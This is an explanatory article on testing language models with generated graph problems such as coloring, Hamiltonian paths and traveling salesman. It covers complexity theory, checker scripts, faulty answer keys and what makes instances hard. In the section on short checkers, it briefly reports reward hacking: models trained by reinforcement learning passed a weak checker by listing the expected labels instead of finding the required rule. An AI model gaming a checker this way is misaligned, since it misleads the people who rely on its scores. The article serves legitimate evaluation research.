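# Testing planning and multi-step reasoning in language models with automatically checked graph problems

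## Graph problems, NP-hardness and why language models are tested on them

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points, called nodes or vertices, with links between some pairs of them, called edges. Towns and the roads between them form a graph, and so do people and their friendships. Many practical problems can be stated as graph problems, such as finding the shortest delivery route or the fewest time slots an exam timetable needs. Since 2023, researchers have given such problems to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to test how well the models plan and reason over several steps. Usually, a script generates a random graph, writes it out as text and sends it to the model with a task. Each specific graph and its task is called an instance. A second script, the checker, tests the model's reply against the rules of the problem.

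### Seven problems on one graph

A graph with five nodes, A to E, and the six edges AB, BC, CD, DE, EA and AC can be drawn as a pentagon with one diagonal.

In *k-coloring* the task is to give each node one of k colors so that no edge joins two nodes of the same color. Three colors are enough here, since the coloring A1, B2, C3, D1, E2 gives different colors to the two ends of each of the six edges. Two colors are not enough, because A, B and C form a triangle. If A has color 1, then B must have color 2, and C is joined to both. The exam timetable is the same problem, with exams as nodes, an edge between any two exams that share a student, and time slots as colors.

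A *Hamiltonian path* visits every node exactly once and moves only along edges. A-B-C-D-E is one. Adding the edge from E back to A makes it a Hamiltonian cycle.

The *traveling salesman problem* adds a distance between every pair of cities, and the task is to find the shortest round trip that visits each city once. The pentagon becomes such a problem if linked nodes are at distance 1 and unlinked nodes are at distance 2. The tour A-B-C-D-E-A then has length 5, which is the shortest possible because a round trip of five cities has five legs and no leg is shorter than 1.

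A *clique* is a set of nodes that all have edges to one another, and *maximum clique* is the task of finding the largest one. Here it is the triangle A, B, C. A clique of four would need four nodes with at least three edges each, and only A and C have that many. A *vertex cover* is a set of nodes that touches every edge, and the task is to find the smallest one. Here A, C and D form a smallest cover. Two nodes are not enough, because covering the triangle's edges takes two of its nodes, and neither of them touches the edge DE.

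*Shortest path* is the task of finding the path with the least total length between two nodes. If every edge has length 1, the shortest path from B to E is B-A-E. If the edge EA has length 5 instead, the shortest path is B-C-D-E, which has more edges but a total length of 3 rather than 6. In *maximum flow*, the numbers on the edges are capacities, like the widths of pipes, and the task is to send as much as possible from a source to a sink. If every edge has a capacity of 1, one unit can flow from B to E through A and another through C and D. The maximum is two units because only two edges leave B.

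### P, NP and what "hard" means

Shortest path and maximum flow can be solved quickly even on very large graphs, but no known method for the other five problems is fast in every case. Complexity theory makes this difference precise. Cook's *The P versus NP Problem* gives the standard definitions. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class P if, for some fixed number k, an algorithm solves it in at most n^k + k steps on every input of length n. Such a bound is called polynomial. If the bound is n², doubling the input length multiplies the work by four, whereas an algorithm that needs 2^n steps doubles its work each time the input grows by one unit.

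NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes answers have a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. If the question is whether a graph can be colored with three colors, the coloring itself is the certificate. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", not "non-polynomial", and every problem in P is also in NP. The definition does not require certificates for no answers. The triangle in the five-node graph proves that two colors are not enough, but there may be no short proof that a large graph cannot be colored with three.

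An NP-complete problem is a problem in NP to which every other problem in NP can be translated in polynomial time. The salesman example used such a translation. Linked nodes were at distance 1 and unlinked nodes at distance 2, so a tour of length 5 exists exactly when the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle. A fast method for the salesman problem would therefore also be a fast method for Hamiltonian cycles. Cook showed in 1971 that satisfiability, the question of whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true, is NP-complete. Karp's *Reducibility among Combinatorial Problems* (1972) extended the result to a long list of classic problems, so either all of them have polynomial-time algorithms or none does.

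An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every NP-complete problem. The term covers problems of finding the best solution as well as yes-or-no questions. NP-hardness describes the worst case as inputs grow, so we can infer little from it about any particular graph with fifteen nodes. Simple rules of thumb often come close to the best answer on NP-hard problems. Karp (2010) called their success a mystery in *Reducibility Among Combinatorial Problems*, a reprint with a new introduction.

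Of the seven problems, shortest path and maximum flow are in P when posed as yes-or-no questions, such as "is there a path of length at most 3?" The yes-or-no versions of coloring with three or more colors, Hamiltonian path, traveling salesman, clique and vertex cover are NP-complete. Coloring with two colors is in P because choosing a color for one node forces its neighbors to take the other color, their neighbors to take the first, and so on, until either every node has a color or two adjacent nodes are forced to share one.

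Whether P equals NP is still an open question, even though an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT (satisfiability with conditions of three variables each) needs at least 2^(cn) steps on n variables, for some constant c above zero. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), pointed out that the new algorithm does not help with traveling salesman, whose best algorithms still take roughly 2^n time, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables. The algorithm does help with three-coloring in theory, since a graph with n nodes needs only 3n variables, but not in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than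 any computer could store.

### Does a solution exist, find one, find the best one

A model can be given the same problem in three forms. For graph coloring, it can be asked to decide whether a given number of colors (such as three) is enough, to find a coloring with that many colors, or to find one with as few colors as possible. Theorists treat these forms as closely related. For example, a fast method for the first could also find the minimum number of colors by testing one color, then two, then three, until the answer is yes.

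A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions will be right about half the time if the questions are balanced. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge*, gave this as their reason for requiring an actual solution, and their generator produces only instances that have at least one. *MathConstraint* (2026) combines the yes-or-no and solution forms by requiring the model either to produce a solution or to report correctly that none exists. This is a stricter test because the model can't assume that a solution exists.

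The third form brings in a distinction between feasible and optimal answers. A coloring of the pentagon with four colors breaks no rule, so it is feasible, but three colors beat it. A checker can confirm feasibility by looking at the edges. Confirming that nothing better exists is another matter, and Yang and colleagues avoid optimization versions for that reason. Others accept the extra work. *NPHardEval* (2023) includes coloring and traveling salesman twice, once as NP-complete yes-or-no questions and once as NP-hard searches for the best answer. (The labels do slip. The same benchmark files the knapsack problem, which is about packing the most valuable load under a weight limit, as NP-complete but states it as a maximization.)

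### How a graph reaches a model, and how the model answers

A language model takes in text and gives back text, so somebody has to put the graph into words. For the five-node graph a prompt might read:

> Here is an undirected graph. Nodes: A, B, C, D, E. Edges: (A,B) (B,C) (C,D) (D,E) (E,A) (A,C). Give every node a color from 1 to 3 so that no edge joins two nodes of the same color. Reply with one line per node, in the form "node: color".

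A graph can be described in text in many ways. *Talk like a Graph* (Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi, 2023) writes a single nine-node graph in nine styles. One lists edges as pairs of numbers. Another lists each node's neighbors, so every edge appears twice, once from each end. Others present nodes as people and edges as friendships or jointly written papers. *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) uses a script to convert a standard file format, with one edge per line, into sentences that each name two connected vertices. When edges have lengths or capacities, the sentences include those too.

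The model then writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the prompt and everything written so far. Unless the tester supplies tools, it works without graph software. Many models first write out intermediate text, called a chain of thought. For the pentagon, this could read "A gets 1; B touches A, so 2; C touches both, so 3; D touches C, so 1; E touches D and A, so 2." This produces the valid coloring given earlier in a single pass, without revising any choice, so a correct answer on this graph is not evidence that a model searched.

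Reasoning models are language models trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. Developers reward replies that reach the right result, which makes similar replies more likely. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples. The extra text gives a model room to try a color, notice a clash and go back.

### From the first tests to the current ones

*Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) introduced NLGraph, an early benchmark with 29,370 problems of eight kinds, from checking whether two nodes are connected to finding maximum flows and Hamiltonian paths. Later in 2023, Fatemi and colleagues asked simpler questions, such as how many edges a node has, to study the effect of wording. Stechly and colleagues used graph coloring to test whether GPT-4 could correct its own mistakes, and *NPHardEval*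 sorted nine tasks by complexity class. *Position*, a survey by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), covers GraphArena and GraCoRe, two collections that widened the range of tasks. By 2025 reasoning models had become the main subject of these tests, and Yang and colleagues built a generator for 25 NP-complete problems. *MathConstraint* has 39 problem types, many of them outside graph theory. The benchmark in *GTA*, published in September 2026, presents graphs of 6 to 60 nodes in four text formats.

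### Why researchers chose these problems

The reason given most often for testing models on graph problems is that a script can always generate new ones. A fixed set of questions loses value as a test once the questions, or close variants of them, appear in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination. The most common way to generate a graph is to go through each pair of nodes and add an edge with some fixed probability. With 14 named nodes there are 91 pairs and therefore 2^91 possible graphs, about 2.5 × 10^27. Many of those are the same graph with the names shuffled, so Stechly and colleagues removed such duplicates. They thought it very unlikely that their graphs, which had 10 to 17 nodes, were in GPT-4's training data, though they acknowledged that this is hard to be certain of. *NPHardEval* describes a plan to replace its questions every month. New questions protect against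 memorized answers, but a model may still have memorized methods, since textbook procedures for coloring a graph are all over the web and Yang and colleagues cite several groups that already train models on generated problems of this type.

The second advantage of graph problems is their adjustable size. Yang and colleagues complain that benchmarks soon become less challenging. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the best scores rose from about 35% to 95% in three years, and on SWE-bench, a set of software repairs, they rose from 7% to 64.6% in eight months. Researchers can make a graph benchmark harder by using bigger graphs. Wang and colleagues used 5 to 10 nodes for their easy Hamiltonian path problems and 11 to 20 for the hard ones. The length of the model's input limits this approach, because the text describing a graph can grow faster than the number of nodes. A graph with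 40 nodes can have 780 edges, and *GTA* keeps its densest graphs small so that every format fits into the model's input.

Yang and colleagues also argue that NP-complete problems are relevant because they occur in routing, scheduling and the study of proteins, and because every problem in NP can be translated into any one of them. The first reason is fair. The second supports their case less than it seems to, because it is a theorem about algorithms, and a language model that colors small graphs well may not be good at planning deliveries. They raise much the same objection to a rival benchmark built on a single type of logic puzzle.

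Answers to graph problems are also easy to mark automatically. Human judgment is slow and expensive; Yang and colleagues put the cost of evaluating a model on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on competing replies, at about $3,000. *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026) notes that even mathematics problems with definite answers can be hard for a script to mark, because the same expression can take many typographical forms. A coloring or a path is a short list of labels, and it need not match a stored answer. Of the 243 ways to give the five nodes one of three colors each, 18 are valid, and a checker that goes through the six edges will accept any of them.

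## How a script checks an answer and how the right answer is known

Checking that a proposed answer to a graph problem obeys the rules takes only the graph, the answer and a few lines of code. Marking can also require knowing the best possible answer, which can take hours to compute and is infeasible to find on large enough graphs.

### Two short checkers

A checker for k-coloring tests that every node has a permitted color and then loops once over the edges:

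```
check_coloring(nodes, edges, k, color):
    for each node v:
        if color[v] is missing or not in 1..k: return "bad color"
    for each edge (u, v):
        if color[u] = color[v]: return "clash"
    return "valid"
```

For the five-node graph and the coloring A1, B2, C3, D1, E2, the second loop compares 1 with 2 (edge AB), 2 with 3 (BC), 3 with 1 (CD), 1 with 2 (DE), 2 with 1 (EA) and 1 with 3 (AC). Every pair differs, so the coloring is valid. If the model had given E color 1, the loop would have stopped at DE. A graph with 40 nodes and all 780 possible edges needs at most 820 tests, one per node and one per edge, and the script can run them without a reference solution.

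The checker for a Hamiltonian path is about as long:

```
check_path(nodes, edges, path):
    if length(path) ≠ number of nodes: return "wrong length"
    for each node v:
        if v is not in path: return "node missed"
    for each two consecutive nodes u, v in path:
        if (u, v) is not an edge: return "no such edge"
    return "valid"
```

Every test here is necessary. For example, a checker without the middle loop would accept A-B-A-B-A, which has five entries and moves only along edges. Gaps like this matter most when developers train a model against the checker, because training reinforces whatever the checker accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, describes a logic benchmark in which models were supposed to find a general rule, but the script tested only the labels that the rule should produce. Models that had gone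 through reinforcement learning listed the labels instead, one of them on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

### Which answers have a short proof

A valid coloring proves a "yes" answer, and a "no" answer sometimes has an equally short proof. For example, four nodes that all have edges to one another need four colors, so naming them proves that three colors are not enough.

Some graphs need four colors even though no four of their nodes are all linked to each other. One example is a cycle of five nodes plus a sixth node, the hub, which is linked to each of the five. Two colors would have to alternate around the cycle, which is impossible with an odd number of nodes, so the cycle needs three. The hub is linked to every node in the cycle, so it needs a fourth. Any four nodes in this graph include at least three from the cycle, and those three can't all be linked because a five-node cycle contains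 no triangle.

That argument is short, but it only works for graphs that contain this sort of shape. No known type of short proof covers every graph that cannot be colored with three colors. If one existed, the "no" answers to every problem in NP would also have short proofs, which most complexity theorists doubt. Trying every coloring always works, but the number of colorings grows quickly. The six-node graph has 3^6 = 729, which a script can check immediately, while a graph with 40 nodes has about 1.2 × 10^19. Good programs skip nearly all of these, but the record of their search can still be far too long to serve as a short proof. For two colors, a short proof always exists, because every graph that cannot be colored with two colors contains a cycle with an odd number of nodes, and pointing to that cycle proves it.

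Maximum flow is the standard example of a problem where the best answer comes with its own proof. Suppose that pipes run from a source s to a sink t through two junctions, a and b, with these capacities:

| Pipe | Capacity | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| s to a | 3 | 2 |
| s to b | 2 | 2 |
| a to b | 1 | 1 |
| a to t | 1 | 1 |
| b to t | 3 | 3 |

The flow is feasible: no pipe carries more than its capacity, two units enter and leave a, and three enter and leave b. Four units reach t. Five are impossible because everything that reaches t must cross a line drawn around s and a, and only three pipes lead out across that line: s to b, a to b and a to t. Their capacities add up to 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. A dividing line like this is called a cut, and no flow can exceed the capacity of any cut. Ford and Fulkerson proved in the 1950s that the largest flow equals the capacity of the smallest cut, so every maximum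 flow has a cut that proves it is maximum. A script can check both the flow and the cut in one pass over the pipes.

A similar proof works for shortest paths. If edge EA of the pentagon has length 5 and every other edge has length 1, the shortest path from B to E has length 3. To prove this, we can label the nodes B0, A1, C1, D2 and E3. The labels at the two ends of each edge differ by at most the edge's length, so every path from B to E has length at least 3.

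Nobody has a general proof of this kind for the traveling salesman problem, maximum clique, smallest vertex cover or the absence of a Hamiltonian path. A tour proves that a round trip of its length is possible, but not that there is no shorter one.

### Where the best answer comes from

For problems in P, benchmark builders can run a textbook algorithm and store the result. *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the answers in NLGraph and in the benchmark of Fatemi and colleagues came from hand-written programs run on generated graphs.

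Exhaustive search can solve small instances of NP-hard problems. *GraphArena* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used it to find the best answers to problems on pieces of real networks, such as flight routes and researchers who have published together. Partly for this reason, it kept the graphs small, with at most 20 cities in the traveling salesman problems. Even 20 cities allow about 6 × 10^16 different round trips, so the search usually avoids listing them all by storing only the length of the shortest route for each set of cities already visited and each possible last city. For 20 cities the table has about 21 million entries, which an ordinary computer can fill. *Rethinking and Benchmarking Large Language Models for Graph Reasoning* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) prints pseudocode for this method, written by a language model that was asked to design an algorithm for GraphArena's salesman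 problems.

Exact solvers such as Gurobi, a commercial program, and OR-Tools, a free package from Google, take a problem stated as variables and constraints and can prove that a solution is optimal. While searching for a shortest tour, the solver tracks the length of the best tour found so far and a lower bound on the length of any tour. It splits the problem into cases, such as tours that use a particular road and tours that don't, and discards any case whose lower bound is no better than the best tour so far. When the best tour's length equals the overall lower bound, that tour is optimal. If time runs out with the best tour at 210 and the bound at 195, the tester knows only that the optimum is between 195 and 210, so it would be a mistake to record 210 as the ground truth.

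*MathConstraint* gives its solvers up to an hour to establish whether an instance has a solution and drops any instance that takes longer. Half of the instances in the harder of its two sets took less than about 2.5 seconds, but the slowest one percent took around 11 minutes or more. Dropping the unfinished instances ensures that every remaining one has a known answer, but it also excludes those that were hardest for the solvers.

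A tester can also evaluate answers without knowing the optimum. Because exact algorithms can take hours on some of their tasks, Tang and colleagues also compared each model's answers with those of three fast methods: a random feasible choice, a greedy heuristic that always takes the best-looking next step, and a more refined approximation algorithm. This shows whether a model beats a simple rule, but not how far either is from the optimum.

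The way to get ground truth with the least computation is to plant a solution, which the generator chooses before it builds the graph. To plant a 3-coloring, a script gives every node a random color and then adds edges only between nodes of different colors. To plant a Hamiltonian path, it shuffles the nodes, links each to the next, and adds random extra edges to hide the path. This takes very little computation at any graph size. It guarantees that a solution exists, but not that the planted one is the best. A graph with a planted 3-coloring may need only two colors, and random edges may create a clique larger than a planted one.

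### A benchmark in which every problem has a solution

In NPPC, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, each type of problem comes with two functions. `generate_instance` takes settings such as the number of nodes and edges and returns a solvable problem. `verify_solution` takes the problem and the model's answer and returns true or false, along with the reason for any failure. For Hamiltonian cycles, an answer can fail for five reasons: the path has the wrong length, doesn't return to its start, doesn't visit every node exactly once, includes a nonexistent node, or uses a nonexistent edge.

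Optimization problems fit this scheme once they have a target. In NPPC, the model must find a tour no longer than a given length, rather than the shortest tour. The limit is 100 for 5 cities, the easiest setting, and 300 for 40 cities. Any tour within the limit counts, even if a shorter one exists.

Guaranteeing that every problem has a solution simplifies marking and avoids testing models on impossible problems. Critics of Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that some of its puzzles had no solution. However, the guarantee also lets a model that has ruled out one of two options adopt the other without testing it, because one of them has to work. In one of the failures that Yang and colleagues print, DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) was looking for a short string that contains every string on a list. It suspected that its candidate was missing some of them, reasoned that a solution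 must exist, and wrote, "So I'll have to take a guess." NPPC also cannot measure whether a model recognizes an impossible task.

### From a reply to a mark

A script must find the answer in the model's text before checking it. In NPPC, models are told to answer in JSON, a format that puts labels and values inside curly braces. The extraction code searches first for a marked block of JSON, then for the word "json" followed by braces, and then for any braces. If there are several matches, it takes the last one. Yang and colleagues made the code lenient because they wanted to test reasoning rather than how well models follow a format.

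Tang and colleagues mark in three steps. A script extracts the proposed path or set of nodes, a second script tests whether it is feasible, and if so the pipeline computes its score, such as the length of a tour, and compares that with the optimum. This leads to four possible outcomes. For the largest clique in the five-node graph, which is A, B, C, they would look like this:

| Reply | Why | Name in GraphArena |
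|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | All three are linked, and no larger clique exists | optimal |
| A, B | They are linked, but C could join them | suboptimal |
| A, B, D | D has no edge to A or B | hallucinatory |
| "The largest clique has three nodes" | There are no nodes to test | missing |

The same split applies to problems in P. For a shortest path, the feasibility test checks whether the path exists, and the optimality test checks whether it has the fewest steps.

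GraphArena includes a real case in which a model gave the right number but the wrong answer. The task was to find the largest group of researchers in a network who had all published with one another. The correct answer was a group of four, which DeepSeek-V2 found. GPT-4o found a group of three that met the condition but was not the largest. Llama 3 8B gave the correct number, four, but named researchers who had not all published with one another. A test that checked only the number would have marked Llama 3 8B right and GPT-4o wrong.

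Counting optimal, feasible and missing answers separately also makes a low score easier to interpret. On the larger NP-complete problems, GPT-4o (August 2024) gave an optimal answer 6.3% of the time but a feasible one 53.4% of the time. In most cases, fewer than 1% of answers were missing.

### Guesses, misread replies and equally good answers

A model can score well on yes-or-no questions while finding few correct solutions. *MathConstraint* reports both how often a model was right about whether a solution exists and how often its whole answer was right. In its harder set of 329 instances, 69.3% have a solution. Without tools, Claude 4.6 Sonnet (February 2026) was right about existence on 72.0% of them, but its whole answer was right on only 18.5%. Always replying "solvable" would have scored 69.3% on existence, and Sonnet came close to doing that, recognizing only 16.8% of the unsolvable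 instances. Always replying "unsolvable" would have scored 30.7% on whole answers, well above Sonnet's score. Sonnet ran without extended thinking, so this isn't its best performance. The gap was smaller for GPT-5.5 (April 2026), the best model in that test, which scored 79.0% on existence and 66.9% on whole answers.

In MathConstraint, a model can still earn full credit by correctly guessing that a problem has no solution. The script can only compare that answer with the stored label, because there is no short certificate to check. A model that answers "solvable" must also give a valid solution to earn any credit.

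A script can fail to extract a correct answer. NPPC's two fallback patterns match only braces that have no other braces inside them. If a model skipped the marked block and wrote its coloring as a list in braces within the outer braces, the code would extract only the inner part, fail to find the label "solution" and record a format error. Format errors can also occur when a reply is cut off. For QwQ-32B, an open model from 2025, they were the main type of error on satisfiability problems at every level of difficulty, mostly because the model reached its 7,500-token limit before it finished reasoning. It is reasonable to count a cut-off reply as wrong, but the error is not evidence of a bad solution.

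In mathematics, a script has to decide whether two expressions are equal, and it can reject many correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 answers that rule-based checkers had rejected, 38.5% of which were correct. In another audit, four set-ups of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correctly rewritten answers. A graph checker avoids most of these errors because it never has to decide whether 1/2 equals 0.5. It still has to extract the answer from the model's response, and that step alone can change scores on one mathematics benchmark by up to 10 points.

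A graph problem can also have several equally good answers, so a script that compares against a single stored answer can reject a correct one. If every edge of the pentagon has length 1, both A-C-D and A-E-D are shortest paths from A to D. The script should instead compute the length of the path it receives. *MathConstraint* uses a more general check. It adds the model's solution to the original problem as extra constraints and runs the solver again. One of its software libraries contains a filter that keeps only one standard numbering of each graph. The filter rejected valid graphs whose nodes were numbered differently, so the developers had to bypass it.

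Benchmarks also differ in the form of answer they require. Hu and colleagues point out that some shortest-path tests require the path and others only its length, so scores for nominally the same task can differ widely.

### Errors in published answer keys

These checks depend on the stored answers being right, and some are not. Hu and colleagues checked the data in earlier graph benchmarks and found several errors. The most instructive is in GraphWiz, a set of nine tasks published in 2024 together with a model trained on them. One task asks whether a graph has a Hamiltonian path, and the answers came from a program that was supposed to try every route and back up at dead ends. At a dead end, its search function returned the text "No path found". The code that called the function tested only whether it had returned anything, so the program treated the message as a finished path and stopped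 searching.

One of the affected questions has nodes 0 to 4 and the edges 0-1, 0-3, 0-4, 0-2, 1-3 and 3-4. Starting at 0 and taking neighbors in the order listed, the program goes to 1, 3 and 4. It gets stuck at 4 because the only unvisited node, 2, connects only to 0. A correct search would back up and eventually try other starting points, but this program reported that no path exists. The answer key lists "No", which is wrong because 2-0-1-3-4 is a Hamiltonian path.

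The bug affects only the "No" labels. The "Yes" labels are sound because any path the program returned was real. The "No" labels include both graphs with no path and graphs where the program's first attempt happened to fail, and a model that finds a path in one of the latter is marked wrong. If the task had required the path itself, the checker at the start of this section would have accepted 2-0-1-3-4 and exposed the faulty label. In an optimization task, a feasible clique of five would likewise expose the error in a key that gives four as the maximum.

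Hu and colleagues corrected the labels before using GraphWiz in their own experiments. *Zero-shot Graph Reasoning via Retrieval Augmented Framework with LLMs* (2025) uses the same nine tasks except Hamiltonian paths, which it left out on the grounds that no labels were public and that computing them was infeasible because the problem is NP-hard. But NP-hardness does not rule out solving a given set of 400 graphs.

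In GraphWiz's second faulty task, the model must decide whether a small graph occurs inside a larger one. The task requires that nodes not linked in the small graph also not be linked in the larger one, but the program called a library function that ignores this condition. The function would find the three-node path x-y-z inside a triangle, for example, although x and z are linked there. GraphInstruct, another collection from 2024, has a task to find the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects all nodes, but it omits the weights, so the question has no determinate answer. It also names the wrong node in a question about PageRank, a measure of a node's importance based on the links that lead to it. According to Hu and colleagues, later work has used the faulty data to train and evaluate models.

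Using well-established software to compute the answer key reduces the risk of errors but doesn't eliminate it. *GraphFuzz* (2025) presents a tool that runs implementations of graph algorithms on generated graphs and looks for crashes and wrong results. In a set of 24-hour runs, it found 18 further bugs. Fifteen were crashes, which a benchmark builder would notice. The other three were logic bugs, including one in a shortest-path algorithm, and discussion of the bug report suggested that several other shortest-path functions had the same problem. The tool finds wrong results by running two implementations on the same graph and comparing the results. Benchmark builders could check their own answer keys this way, but they would need a second implementation. Most of the 17 problems added in those runs had none, so the tool could check those only for crashes.

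## What makes one graph problem harder than another

Benchmark builders can make a question harder by taking a problem from a harder complexity class, using a bigger graph, or choosing graphs on which the usual shortcuts fail. Complexity class has the most theory behind it, but it predicts models' scores poorly at the graph sizes used in these tests. Size matters more, though two graphs with the same number of nodes can differ greatly in difficulty depending on the number and arrangement of their edges.

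### Scores by complexity class

*NPHardEval* groups its nine tasks by complexity class. Each task has ten levels with ten questions each, for a total of 900 questions. The three tasks in P are finding a number's position in an array after sorting it, counting the fewest edits that turn one string into another, and finding the shortest path. The three NP-complete tasks are the yes-or-no versions of graph coloring and traveling salesman, and the knapsack problem. The three NP-hard tasks are finding a coloring with the fewest colors, the shortest tour, and a meeting schedule that suits as many participants as possible. In the yes-or-no coloring task, level 1 has graphs with 6 nodes and about 6 edges. Each further level adds one node and two edges, so level 10 has 15 nodes and about 24 edges.

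The benchmark's main score, weighted accuracy, gives the higher levels more weight:

> WA = (1·A₁ + 2·A₂ + … + 10·A₁₀) / 55

A₁ is the fraction of level-1 questions the model gets right, A₂ is the fraction at level 2, and so on. The weights sum to 55. A model that gets everything right up to level 5 and nothing after that scores 15/55, or 0.27, although it answers half the questions correctly.

Across twelve models from 2023 and earlier, the average was 0.24 on the P tasks, 0.25 on the NP-complete tasks and 0.02 on the NP-hard tasks. The drop to the last group looks like an effect of complexity class. But if class were the cause, the models should also have done better on P than on NP-complete problems, and on average they didn't. Scores on the individual tasks help to explain this. Here are those of GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest model overall, and Mistral 7B, a small open model:

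| Task | Group | GPT-4 Turbo | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in a sorted array | P | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Fewest edits between strings | P | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| Shortest path | P | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| Coloring, yes or no | NP-complete | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Traveling salesman, yes or no | NP-complete | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Knapsack | NP-complete | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Coloring, fewest colors | NP-hard | 0.08 | 0.21 |
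| Traveling salesman, shortest tour | NP-hard | 0.08 | 0.00 |

(On the ninth task, meeting scheduling, only GPT-4 Turbo had any success, and not much.)

Mistral 7B averaged 0.07 on the P tasks and 0.40 on the NP-complete ones, but this doesn't show that it is better at NP-complete problems. Its whole NP-complete score comes from the two yes-or-no tasks, where random guessing would score about 0.5 if half of the correct answers are yes. *NPHardEval* lists lucky guesses among its limitations. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.14 on yes-or-no traveling salesman, far below what guessing would get. Perhaps most of the correct answers were the same and GPT-4 Turbo usually gave the other one, or perhaps the script could not read many of its replies. Either way, the score is weak evidence of how hard the problem is.

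The drop from NP-complete to NP-hard has a similar explanation. Coloring and traveling salesman are in both groups, and GPT-4 Turbo's coloring score fell from 0.73 to 0.08 when the task changed from answering yes or no to producing a best coloring. *NPHardEval* describes its NP-hard tasks as not reducible to NP-complete problems, but this is wrong for traveling salesman. With a fast program for the yes-or-no version, we could find the minimum tour length by trying different limits, as with the number of colors. Then we could make one road at a time extremely long and check whether a tour of the minimum length still exists. If it does, we leave the road long, and otherwise we restore its original length. The roads that still have their original length at the end form a shortest tour. So a fast method for one version gives a fast method for the other, and the gap in scores mostly reflects how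 much the model has to get right in its reply.

GPT-4 Turbo's results are the best evidence that complexity class is a measure of difficulty. Its average score fell from 0.72 on tasks in P to 0.35 on NP-complete tasks, but its scores within P ranged from 0.54 to 1.00. A fair comparison would need tasks in each class to have the same form of answer and graphs of similar size.

### Size and the number of candidates

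NP-hardness concerns how solving time grows in the worst case, and the graphs in these tests are small. There are 3^15, or about 14 million, ways to give 15 nodes one of three colors each, and an ordinary computer can test all of them in seconds. For nine cities there are 20,160 round trips to compare. With the starting city fixed, the other eight can be visited in 40,320 orders, but only half need checking because a tour and its reverse have the same length.

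The number of candidates doesn't predict difficulty well when a good method exists. If all 15 nodes have edges to one another, about 17 billion different paths connect any two of them, over a thousand times the number of ways to assign three colors to the nodes. Shortest path is still the easier problem, because Dijkstra's algorithm finds the distance to the nearest node first, then the next nearest, and looks at each of the 105 edges at most twice.

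Unlike a computer program, a language model without tools has to write down most of its intermediate work. Listing all 20,160 tours of nine cities at one token per city would take about 180,000 tokens, about 24 times the 7,500-token limit that cut off QwQ-32B in the benchmark of Yang and colleagues. So an instance that is tiny for a solver can still be too large for a model to solve by listing every possibility.

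A benchmark's levels also don't measure difficulty on a fixed scale. Between levels 1 and 10 of the coloring task in *NPHardEval*, a question's weight in the score grows tenfold, while the number of possible three-color assignments grows by a factor of 19,683. *NPHardEval* describes its linear weights as a simplification.

### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026, theorists used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to estimate how fast the work on many graph problems must grow. For example, the hypothesis implied that maximum clique on n nodes takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero, as Lance Fortnow explains on Computational Complexity. Anthropic and OpenAI then refuted the hypothesis independently at about the same time. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October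 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. The algorithm also counts the satisfying assignments. A month later, the consultant John D. Cook reported a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

OpenAI's algorithm needs roughly 2^(c·n·log log n / √log n) steps for n variables. The fraction log log n / √log n approaches zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below any fixed multiple of n. The fraction shrinks very slowly, though. With logarithms to base 2, it is about 0.97 at a million variables and 0.66 at 2^100.

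The algorithm speeds up a graph problem only if the translation into satisfiability needs few variables. Maximum clique and smallest vertex cover meet this condition, as three-coloring does. One variable per node can record whether the node belongs to the set, and a few more per node are enough to count the set's members. The lower bound for maximum clique that Fortnow mentions is therefore false, as is the hypothesis. He also mentions a bound for finding a clique of a given size k, under which no algorithm can do much better than trying all sets of k nodes. That bound is no longer supported, but it may still be true.

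OpenAI's bound does not help with Hamiltonian path, for the same reason it does not help with traveling salesman. A natural translation has to record each node's position on the path, which takes about log n variables per node, or n log n in total. With that many variables, the exponent in the bound grows faster than n, so the bound is worse than the roughly 2^n steps that older methods take.

None of this changes a test with small graphs, where, by the calculation of Szeider, OpenAI's algorithm is no better than exhaustive search.

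### Where the hard instances are

Random instances of an NP-complete problem are often easy. The best-known example is 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions, called clauses, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Each clause involves three variables, and at least one of its three parts has to hold. Whether a random formula has a satisfying assignment depends mainly on the number of clauses per variable. With 100 variables, one almost always exists for 300 random clauses and almost never for 600. For large formulas, the change happens abruptly at about 4.267 clauses per variable. Computer scientists call this a phase transition, a term from physics for abrupt changes such as water freezing.

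The average number of satisfying assignments gives a rough estimate of where the transition occurs. A random assignment violates a given clause with probability 1/8, so a formula with n variables and m clauses has on average 2^n × (7/8)^m satisfying assignments. That average drops below 1 at about 5.2 clauses per variable. The actual transition occurs at a lower ratio because a few formulas with very many solutions raise the average.

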